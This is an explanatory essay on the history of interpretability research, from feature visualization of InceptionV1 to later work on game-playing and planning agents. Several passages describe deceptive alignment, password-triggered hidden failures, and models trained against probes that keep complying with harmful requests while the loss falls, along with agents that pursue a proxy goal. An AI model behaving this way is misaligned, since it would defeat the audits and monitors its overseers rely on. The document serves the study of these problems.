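# Doubts in the Alignment Community About Visualizing Image Classifiers, 2016–2019, and How They Fared

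## What feature visualization was, and who argued about it

Feature visualization is a method for studying a trained neural network by generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of it. Researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, developed much of it on image classifiers, which are networks that assign an image to a category. Some of them later continued the work at the AI company OpenAI. Between 2016 and 2019 a few of these researchers, above all Chris Olah, argued that learning to interpret image classifiers would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Other people shared Olah's worry about AGI but doubted that lessons from image classifiers would apply to systems that use language, make plans, exceed human ability or deceive the people testing them. Both groups cared about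 alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

### From pixels to activations

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and outputs a probability for each category. It has hidden layers between input and output. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) puts the typical number of layers at 10 to 30 in total. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers in a small patch by its weights and adds up the products. A simple nonlinear step turns this sum into an activation, which is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The next layer does the same to these activations.

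*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the output of one layer as a cube of activations. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the filter that produced the activation. A neuron is one filter at one position, and a channel is the same filter at all positions. The paper counts hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. "Unit" below means a channel.

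Developers show the network millions of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network classifies them correctly. Nobody chooses what each filter detects, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out. Broadly, early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures and patterns, and still later ones to parts of objects.

Most of the work in this debate used one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a 22-layer network that set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Olah and Satyanarayan's group chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to people, and said in 2018 that they were still investigating why. The debate therefore relied mostly on a network that seemed easier than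 usual to interpret, which matters for any claim about networks in general.

### Drawing what a unit responds to

The basic idea predates Google's work. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the methods, credit it to Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others, under the name activation maximization. It amounts to solving

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

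where x is an image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives that image, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The solution x* is the image for which the bracket is largest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this form to draw whole classes, with the sum of squared pixel values as R. They maximized the raw score of a class instead of its probability, because the probability can rise merely through a fall in the scores of the other classes.

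If a unit took nothing more than a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x, one could solve this on paper. With Simonyan's penalty the best image is w/2λ, which is just a picture of the weights, with λ setting the contrast. A unit deep in a network depends on the pixels through many nonlinear steps, so researchers have to search for a good image instead. They use gradient ascent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂x − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂x

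The first derivative gives how much a small increase in each pixel would raise the unit's activation. The second gives the same for the penalty, and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Take unit 143 of mixed4a, an intermediate layer of InceptionV1, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) discuss in *Feature Visualization*. With the settings they report for the images in that article, the procedure runs as follows:

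1. Fill an image with random noise and freeze the network's weights.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, all at random.
3. Run the image through the network as far as mixed4a and read off how strongly unit 143 responds.
4. Compute the gradient of that response with respect to the image, and change the image a little in the direction that raises it.
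5. Go back to step 2, for 2,560 steps in all.

This recipe has no explicit R(x). The random shifts and rotations take its place, because a pattern that activates the unit only at one exact alignment does not build up over many steps. The researchers also adjusted the image's wave-like frequency components instead of its individual pixels, which in practice reduced fine-grained noise.

The first picture generated for unit 143 contained a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader might well have concluded that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward. The images mainly had the texture of fur in common. Photographs that activated the unit also suggested that it responds to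 fur, and one of them showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The first picture had suggested the wrong description even though it activated the unit strongly.

### What the penalty does, and what it costs

Without a penalty or a substitute for one, the search ends in noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks like colored static to a person. The same three researchers had reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that direct gradient ascent quickly produced unrecognizable images that a network classified with more than 99.99% confidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to fully understand why this happens, but they thought an important part of the cause was that classifiers skip positions and pool neighboring values as they shrink the image from layer to layer, which leaves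 a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. This static reveals a real weakness in the network, but photographs do not contain it, so it gives little help in working out what a unit does on ordinary inputs.

Researchers tried many remedies. Some penalized differences between neighboring pixels or blurred the image at every step, which suppresses noise but also legitimate sharp edges. Others trained a second network to produce realistic images and searched only among its outputs. This gives the most photographic results but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the unit under study and which from the second network.

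The essay *I know it when I see it* (2017) applied this objection to the whole method, arguing that the penalty is already an interpretation because the researcher decides what a readable picture looks like before the search begins. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had partly answered this. They had checked InceptionV1's neurons using pictures made without a second image-producing network, so anything in a picture was there because it made the neuron fire, and had compared the results with real photographs. The fur example suggests that such checks work, at least when a person examines a single unit carefully.

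Some units still had no simple description. Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took cases like this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study, but they admitted they had almost no idea how to choose which combinations of neurons to study instead.

### Why look inside a model at all

Researchers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images it was not trained on. Mordvintsev and colleagues found an example of what this can miss. When they generated images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, possibly because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell on its own. If the test photographs never do either, a network that has learned to treat the arm as part of the dumbbell scores as well as one that has not.

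People worried about AGI feared the same gap, with much higher stakes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore covers the mess up or disables its own vision. They also imagined a robot that learns habits in an office and applies them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that people giving feedback can correct a model only for faults that show up while they are watching, and that some faults may have no consequences on the problems used in training. The article proposes letting people also give feedback on how the model reaches its decisions, but warns that a model trained to look good in such an interface may end up fooling its users.

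The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal, which it would pursue later. The term dates from 2019, though the worry is older. Such a model would pass more tests of the same sort, so they would give little reassurance, but examining its computation might give more. The more ambitious goal was mechanistic understanding, which means knowing the algorithm a network uses to produce its output. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, compare this change of approach to psychology's move from behaviorism, which studied only observable behavior, to cognitive neuroscience.

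### The main works and the people

Five publications mark out the period:

- DeepDream, 2015. *Inceptionism* appeared on June 18 and showed photographs altered to exaggerate whatever a given layer had detected. Two weeks later its authors released their code in *DeepDream*, and artists took it up.
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016. It set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Transparency is not one of them and gets a single line in a list of related topics.
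- *Feature Visualization*, November 7, 2017. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published it in *Distill*, an online journal devoted to clear and interactive explanation of machine learning, with pictures for every channel of InceptionV1.
- *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, March 6, 2018. It combined these pictures with attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to a particular classification, and it closed on the hope that such tools would help in building aligned AI.
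- *Activation Atlas*, March 6, 2019. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) averaged activations from many images, visualized the averages and laid them out as a map of what a network has learned. It was a joint effort of Google and OpenAI.

Olah was a Google intern in 2015 and a Google Brain researcher by 2016. By 2019 he was at OpenAI with the Clarity team, which worked on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models, which many writers also call transparency). Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote the fullest early statement of Olah's safety argument, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), for the AI Alignment Forum. Olah replied that the post was "pretty accurate", but he asked readers to credit the ideas to the community around *Distill* more than to him, and cautioned that not everyone in that community agreed with him about safety.

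Paul Christiano works on methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Olah while at the University of California, Berkeley, and then moved to OpenAI. In a 2018 essay he considered transparency as one of several defenses against a model's worst failures. Rohin Shah and Daniel Filan were doctoral students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016 to study how to build AI that serves human preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, had worked on the dangers of very advanced AI since well before deep learning came to dominate the field. Amodei and colleagues described its work as more philosophical than their own and little concerned with modern machine learning.

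These people argued mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site long interested in AI risk, on the AI Alignment Forum, its more specialized sister site, which opened in 2018, and on personal blogs. They did not form two camps. In a comment on evhub's post, Shah defended the view that it is good for people to understand AI techniques better even if that makes AGI arrive sooner. Filan thought some of the research directions were promising, but he did not think the public evidence was enough to convince a reader of that unless they deferred to researchers who were already optimistic.

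### How much of the argument survives in writing

Written doubts from 2016 and 2017 are scarce, and the Alignment Forum did not yet exist. *Concrete Problems* has a line on transparency about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. It cites four papers there but takes no position on whether the answer would help with AGI. People did discuss the subject. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* thanks Christiano, Dario Amodei, Ajeya Cotra and three others for conversations on how interpretability relates to safety, but does not record what they said.

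Much of the surviving record of these doubts is in comment threads, or in summaries by people who disagreed with them. One of Shah's doubts, that transparency is unlikely to help if AI abilities jump suddenly, appears under the 2019 post only in another commenter's paraphrase. The worry that transparency research might speed up AI development appears mainly in the same commenter's summary of the post's reply to it, a summary that evhub confirmed was correct. Filan reviewed the post about a year after it appeared. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the strongest argument against the work since before the post came out had been tractability, meaning whether anyone could understand powerful systems at all. He did not say how long before, and he cited no earlier text. His memory may well be right, but it is weak evidence for how widely people held the objection in 2016, or in what form.

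## The case for starting with image classifiers

Olah argued for interpretability in general. Image classifiers mattered because he and his colleagues had made real progress on them, and he expected that progress to continue on more powerful systems. Hubinger, posting as evhub, set out the argument on November 1, 2019. He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and called it his own interpretation. He listed four uses for interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

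### Four uses

The most important use was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they had. If it had learned a dangerous proxy, meaning something that only correlated with the intended goal during training, they would discard the model and train another. Olah wanted audits to catch problems reliably instead of by luck, and to continue throughout development. His team practised with an auditing game in which one researcher alters a network and another has to find the change without looking at the network's mistakes. For example, the altered network might label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Hubinger's condition for all this was that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

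In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano described a kind of failure that ordinary testing cannot catch. The model fails only when its input meets a condition that is easy to check but hard to construct, such as containing a secret password. Testers could try inputs for years without triggering the failure, but someone who could see the model checking for the password would not need to trigger it. Christiano thought it plausible that interpretability could find such failures, and said that people at MIRI were sure it could not.

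Olah also hoped that machine learning researchers would design models more deliberately, by working out why one model succeeds and building the next accordingly. They mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score. Understanding why a model succeeds should also teach them how it might fail. He expected an indirect benefit as well, since researchers who understood part of a model might start to worry about the rest. Similarly, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but after seeing one proper structural analysis they would notice when such an analysis was missing.

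This would require the whole field to change. Universities hired and promoted people mainly for conference papers that beat a benchmark, so Olah founded *Distill* to give interpretability work the standing of a journal publication. He thought the subject would attract researchers who could not afford large training runs. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already trace circuits and pathways in living things.

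Interpretability could also provide feedback on a model's reasoning, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had proposed. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work. Hubinger added that interpretability could help an amplified overseer, a human assisted by many AI systems, judge a model that no human could judge alone. He had in mind model diffing, a technique the Clarity team was developing to compare models in terms of concepts. An overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

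Researchers have since used language models to test the 2018 article's warning that such feedback may teach a model to fool its users. Their feedback came from probes, small classifiers that read a property such as harmfulness off a model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that with fixed probes, the training loss could fall to zero while the model went on complying with harmful requests. Updating the probes as the model changed made it less harmful and more honest, and newly fitted probes could still detect both properties. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had reported a similar result, in which retrained probes regained high accuracy. However, the paper noted that toxicity is easy to see in a model's outputs, and it had not yet tested deception. These experiments support both the proposal and the warning,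 but they test a weaker kind of feedback than the one Olah described, because a probe picks up what a model represents and not how it computes its answer.

The last use was "microscope AI", in which people would train a model only to predict and then look inside it to see what it had learned. They might, for example, learn about languages by looking inside Google Translate. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI agents, and a year later Filan wrote that he knew of nothing new that anyone had learned about Go by looking inside Go programs.

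### Turning a network back into code

All of these uses require that people can understand a powerful network. Hubinger reported that one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah thought very strong interpretability was possible at all.

Olah compared the work to running a compiler in reverse. A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine instructions that they mostly cannot. Training produces something like the machine instructions without anyone having written the program, and Olah proposed to recover one. It might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code, but people would be able to understand it, and it would be faithful to the network. He contrasted this with most other interpretability work, which aimed to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

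Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divided the job into two steps, neither of them easy. Researchers first have to work out correctly what every neuron stands for, and then they have to understand the weights that connect the neurons. The Clarity team had already found a simple example. To recognize a dog whichever way it faces, a convolutional network detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, and then combines the two. Someone who has identified the units involved could read the connection roughly as

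dog = max(0, w₁·left + w₂·right + b)

where "left" and "right" are the activations of the two earlier units, w₁ and w₂ are positive weights, and b is a constant learned in training. In words, there is a dog if there is a dog facing left or a dog facing right.

These activations can take any value, though, so the unit registers more or less of a dog. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, raised this problem in a comment on evhub's post. Networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, so he did not see how the code could give exactly the same outputs as the network. He was also unsure how it could work if "faithful" only meant capturing the important elements. He asked whether anyone had tried to reverse compile a toy network of, say, 100 neurons, and if not, what the earliest meaningful test would be.

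Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied after discussing the question with Olah, though he did not claim to speak for him. He wrote that exactly identical outputs were nearly impossible because of the quirks of computer arithmetic. His working definition was that the interpretable network should be able to replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". This allows rounding weights up or down and deleting those that make no difference, but Goh ruled out interpretable approximations. He also saw no need for the code to be discrete, since people can understand numerical algorithms such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive points in images. On this view, the formula for the dog unit is already readable code.

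Goh's definition is testable, but accuracy is a loose measure for safety purposes. Two classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate can disagree on up to 20 percent of images if they make their mistakes on different ones. A replacement could also match the original on every test photograph but differ on the rare inputs that an auditor most needs to know about.

In the earliest test, Goh said, the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model". In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Olah's team worked out from the weights of InceptionV1 how it detects curves, then used the same ideas to build a small network by hand. The hand-built curve detectors responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that people can recover a real algorithm from trained weights, though it covers only one family of units and the match was approximate.

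Olah had also thought that people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. That turned out to be too simple, because some neurons respond to unrelated things, like the one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) examined the early layers with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. It found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and had not been apparent from individual neurons, even though people had studied the network for years.

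Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, came close to applying Goh's standard to an entire language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u v^T

Each piece reads one pattern (v) from the incoming activations and writes one pattern (u) in response. About 10,000 pieces were used at all, and the model needed an average of about 205 at each position in a text. With all its pieces, the rebuilt model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. When the researchers wholly or partly removed the pieces their method identified as unnecessary for a given input, the figure dropped to between 8 and 27 percent, depending on how they removed them. That falls short of Goh's definition, which allows people to delete only what makes no difference. The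 measure is harsh because the last part of training brings small gains, and the model's prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 3.02 at worst. The only comparable figure the researchers knew of was 10 percent, for replacing a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes another approach, "replacement models" that exactly reproduce a language model's activations on a particular prompt. To build one, researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, and add a correction for the remaining error in every layer. This requires running the original first, so the replacement cannot substitute for it.

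*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) gave a clear but limited answer to Dai's question about a toy network. The researchers gave two large language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the rules of the video game Breakout and the weights of a network with 64 hidden units that plays it, and told them not to run the network. Each model translated the network into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

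However, GPT-6 Astra had written that network by planning a strategy and encoding it in the weights, so there was a program to recover. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and the largest were so large that the units making the decisions always switched fully on or off, so the continuity that worried Dai hardly mattered. An ordinarily trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small. When Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks they had trained on three new games, it reliably described where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For Whac-A-Mole, it described the player catching a mole by stepping on it, but the player actually has to choose the action that normally does nothing. GPT-6 Astra had no tools in that test, so the comparison is not quite fair, but all the exact translations were of networks that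 language models had written.

Dai also objected that the approach would be inefficient. Combining machine learning with reverse compilation and feedback on process seemed to him to amount to "programming by nudging", like starting from a random piece of code and changing it little by little until it became an AI. He wondered whether Olah was assuming that future systems would learn from far less feedback. Goh's reply did not address this. Later work partly answers the objection by automating the feedback. *Features as Rewards* (2026) fitted simple probes to a model's internal features and used the probes' scores as a reward to train a model to make factually correct claims. The probes needed relatively little data because the model had already learned the relevant features. But adjusting one property of a model that ordinary training has already built is a much smaller job than the one Dai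 had in mind.

### What early success and failure show

Ben Pace, who worked on the Alignment Forum's website, commented under evhub's post that people seemed to decide in very different ways whether to keep working on something. Olah had made progress in understanding networks and saw no principled reason why it should stop, while Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had tried but made little progress and saw no principled reason why she would ever reach full understanding.

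Olah accepted this account of his optimism. He said people usually replied that other kinds of model, such as those that use language or make plans, would be different, and he thought this concern was reasonable. But he offered "a small consideration in the other direction". He believed that in 2013 nobody had expected this much progress on understanding vision models, and that many people had thought really understanding them was impossible. Critics who respond to every success by naming a harder kind of network risk changing the standard after it has been met.

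The claim about 2013 rests on Olah's memory. Amodei has since written that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes, but he is not an independent source. He heads Anthropic, where Olah later worked, and admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colors his view. Still, Olah's description of his own early work makes the claim believable, because anyone judging by results in 2014 would have had good reason to be pessimistic. He spent about three years largely on false starts, such as visualizing very small networks, and after DeepDream he needed about two more to learn how to use it as a scientific tool.

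Pace also quoted Christiano from the AI Impacts interview. Christiano had said that you should not infer much about how hard a problem is from a few failed attempts, because people often solve such problems after ten years of effort. He was talking about alignment as a whole and about MIRI's pessimism, not about interpretability in particular. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, put the point more generally, writing that the fact that many AI safety problems remain unsolved is not much evidence of their difficulty.

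Bayes' rule shows why this can be right:

odds of "hopeless" after a failure = odds before × P(failure if hopeless) / P(failure if solvable)

As a made-up example, suppose a first attempt fails 95 percent of the time on problems that nobody will ever solve, and 80 percent of the time on problems that someone eventually will. A person who starts at even odds should, after seeing one failure, put the chance that the problem will never be solved at only about 54 percent.

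The same rule limits what Olah can conclude from success. Progress on vision models is strong evidence about AGI only if it would have been unlikely in a world where understanding later stalls. But researchers might well have worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves even if no one ever understands a system that plans. Christiano's remark is therefore a good reason not to give up because of Taylor's experience, but it gives little reason to expect Olah's progress to continue. Christiano was also most hopeful about clean problems that make sense on paper, and thought messier ones were more likely to take a great deal of work. Accounting for every part of a trained network is a very messy problem. Olah said he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", and did not claim to be working from a forecast.

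### The worry about speeding up AGI

If interpretability helps people design better models, it may also help them build AGI sooner. Hubinger raised this concern and answered, "Yes, it probably does". Olah agreed that this was a drawback but was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed it. For him, the main question was whether designers who understand their models can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. If they can, AI advances faster, but researchers also move to building systems they understand, which Olah expected to help alignment a great deal. If they cannot, interpretability does not speed up AI progress, and people can still use it for auditing.

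Raymond Arnold, who posted as Raemon, was cautious about this argument because it seemed clever. He imagined a world in which opaque AI could never reach general intelligence, but moderately well understood designs could, without being reliable enough to align. In that world, some understanding would be more dangerous than none, because it would let people build AGI without knowing how to make it safe.

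Hubinger doubted that opacity would be a permanent barrier to AGI, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods in machine learning were already powerful. He also thought people should compare the available routes to AGI with one another. Interpretability opens up routes that are easier to align, and this is a gain even if one of them is also the fastest, because developers who take the fastest route regardless of safety will then be on a safer one. He admitted it was unclear how much safer.

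Shah objected to Arnold's framing of the problem. He argued that in nearly every branch of science and engineering, people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately. Random tinkering seems to work in AI only because outsiders do not see the failed attempts. In his view, understanding AI better directly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want. Arnold's fear also required assuming that there is a stage at which systems are capable but not safe, and that the field had not yet reached it. Shah gave less weight to arguments that needed more such assumptions. He added that if the dangerous stage did come first, nobody would have a chance of solving alignment, and the best plan might be to race through that stage or to work in secret. This last point does not fully answer Arnold, who had given his scenario only moderate probability.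 Shah also granted that his own view would be less accurate if AI abilities jumped suddenly.

Olah replied that automated search and the existing style of machine learning were so far ahead of principled design that interpretability would bring significant benefits well before it sped anything up. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought people in the discussion were confusing two kinds of understanding. He thought that understanding what a particular trained model computes is great for safety, while understanding why an architecture or training method works well helps capabilities a lot but safety little.

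Olah replied that many people expect understanding trained networks to lead to understanding how to design better ones. Researchers usually learn little more from an experiment than whether the loss went up or down, and they could learn far more by understanding the resulting model. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so a designer who wanted the network to handle such shapes better might add neurons there. But while his team was working this out, someone else had simply added a lot of layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

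That supports Olah's claim about 2019, but his other evidence was less reassuring. The year before, he had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that once interpretability could do this, it would grow much faster but also start to advance capabilities. His reassurance therefore applied only until interpretability could improve models, which was one of his main hopes for the field.

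On Arnold's premise, later events favor Hubinger. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) said that its family of methods would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to decompose the leading language models. Developers had thus built systems as capable as GPT-6 Astra without anyone being able to decompose them this way, so opaque methods have evidently advanced far on their own. So far, it looks more like deliberate design does not win Olah's bet, and the field gets neither the acceleration nor the shift to systems it understands.

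## Whether understanding vision carries over to language, planning and agents

In a comment on evhub's post, Olah summed up the usual reply to his optimism as "models with X are different and your approach won't work". He listed six common values of X: a lack of visual features, recurrence, reinforcement learning, planning, really large size, and language. He thought the concern was more reasonable for some of these than for others, and he could imagine the work stalling and never helping with more powerful systems. His complaint about moving goalposts is easier to judge one X at a time, because people expected trouble with each for different reasons. Large size mostly adds labor, but the other five raise problems of their own.

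### Why other models might be harder

Feature visualization produces pictures, which people are good at reading. In a 2020 exchange with Filan, Shah argued that researchers who study image classifiers benefit from a familiar input, and that unfamiliar inputs, in areas such as DNA, drug structures, protein folding and mathematical intuition, would presumably be a lot harder. He added that AI would pass human ability much sooner in these areas, so researchers would have fewer concepts of their own to describe what a network does. Filan thought this was a minor disadvantage because specialists usually know what their data mean. He argued that someone who understands the input can work out what the first parts of a network do with it, then what the next parts do with that, and so on to the output.

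Gradient ascent is also harder to apply to text. It improves an image by changing each pixel slightly, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car". Researchers can instead adjust the numbers that represent tokens inside a model, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any text.

Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step and carry a memory from one step to the next. A unit's behavior therefore depends on everything the network has received so far, which a single picture cannot show. One LessWrong commenter, writing about the work of Olah's team in 2020, imagined a recurrent network that implements a finite state machine, a device that moves among a fixed set of internal states. The commenter thought such a mechanism might well be hard to unravel yet important to the computation.

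In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Olah himself believed that agents trained this way could cause a much wider range of accidents than models trained on fixed data. Filan pointed out that a trained system may affect which situations it encounters, so those it met early in training may not represent later ones. Unlike a classifier, whose mistakes don't change which images it is shown next, an agent that takes a wrong turn has to deal with wherever it arrives.

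Planning adds another difficulty, because a plan is about things that are not in the input. Byrnes observed that a machine cannot vacuum a floor without modeling what its motor settings will do. To understand the machine, someone has to find the futures it considers and how it chooses among them, and a catalog of the objects it recognizes would contain neither. Pace asked whether anyone at Clarity could make a crisp claim about how optimization enters a system and what in a transparent system would let people find and remove that optimization, though he did not think this was an easy request.

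Filan made the opposite guess about planning, which he thought was far more likely than image recognition to involve "crisp mathematisable algorithms". Programmers have written planning algorithms by hand for decades. Minimax, which picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad, takes only a few lines of code. Nobody has written a rule that short for telling a hundred breeds of dog apart, which is part of what InceptionV1 had to learn. If Filan was right, Olah's team had started with one of the messier cases.

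### An agent that plays a video game

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested whether understanding vision carries over to reinforcement learning, in a project guided by Olah. They trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a game where the player runs and jumps right, past buzzsaws and moving enemies, to collect a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes. The network received one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and produced a probability for each of nine actions and a value, roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level. After about two billion training steps, it failed about one level in 200.

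Feature visualization barely worked, and in every layer except the first, the procedure that had produced fur and dog heads from InceptionV1 gave featureless clouds of color. The team changed the random shifts, penalized extreme colors, tried other objectives and retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but none of these changes noticeably helped. Other researchers had already run into similar trouble with agents that play Atari games.

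The team did better with real frames from the game. They collected a few thousand, looked for directions in the third convolutional layer that were often active together, and displayed the patches of the frames that activated each direction most. Some directions clearly corresponded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The researchers then measured how much each of these contributed to the network's value estimate. If a is the list of activations in the layer and F is everything the network does after it, they computed

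contribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In words, they turned the whole layer up gradually from zero to its actual level and added up how strongly the value responded to each activation along the way. The contributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0), so the method divides the whole change in value among the activations. Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. The method also exposed errors. In one frame the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

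To check this account, the researchers edited the network. For a direction v that seemed to stand for buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

which is the original activation with its component along v removed. The share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then caused it. It also showed how much they had missed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2 percent of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

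The team explained the uneven results with what they called the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops features people can understand at a given level, such as whole objects, when its training data vary a lot at that level, but not when they vary little. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the team could interpret the features that detect them. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns, so a network can recognize them from a few pixels, and such shortcuts may behave unpredictably on the strange images that gradient ascent produces. The game also has only a few rules, and the team could not decipher the later features, which seemed to be mixtures of combinations of objects.

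They tested the hypothesis by training networks on between 100 and 100,000 different levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense. Averaged over both judges and two training runs, the share rose from 20 percent with 100 levels to 84 percent with 100,000. The share of new levels that the agents completed also rose, from about 63 to 99 percent. But the judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one network, one judge rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is true, it favors Olah over his critics, because the powerful systems the critics worried about train on far more varied data than CoinRun.

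The experiment tested less than it might seem to. The team chose a network without memory to avoid having to visualize several frames at once, and they used five convolutional layers instead of twelve because this made the features easier to interpret. They also understood how the network recognizes objects much better than how it uses them to choose an action.

That gap matters for safety. Other researchers later trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then moved it. The agents ran skillfully to the far right of the level and often missed the coin. The OpenAI team had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network can weight the two in many ways and still make the same predictions. People could therefore correctly identify a coin detector, and show that coins raise the predicted value, without learning whether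 the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

### Networks that plan

The puzzle game Sokoban requires more planning. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward alone, without anyone programming it to search. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would push a box off it. The predictions, drawn on the board, formed a route that improved as the network did more computation. The researchers could steer the agent along a different route by altering the activations to encode that route.

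Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a Sokoban network of the same kind. They found channels that represent moving in a particular direction, and filters that extend a path forward and backward across the board. The strength of the activations determines which of several competing paths survives. This resembles bidirectional search, a textbook algorithm that works from the start and the goal at once. Unlike the textbook version, the network treats each box separately instead of representing the whole state of the board, and each layer keeps its own version of the plan.

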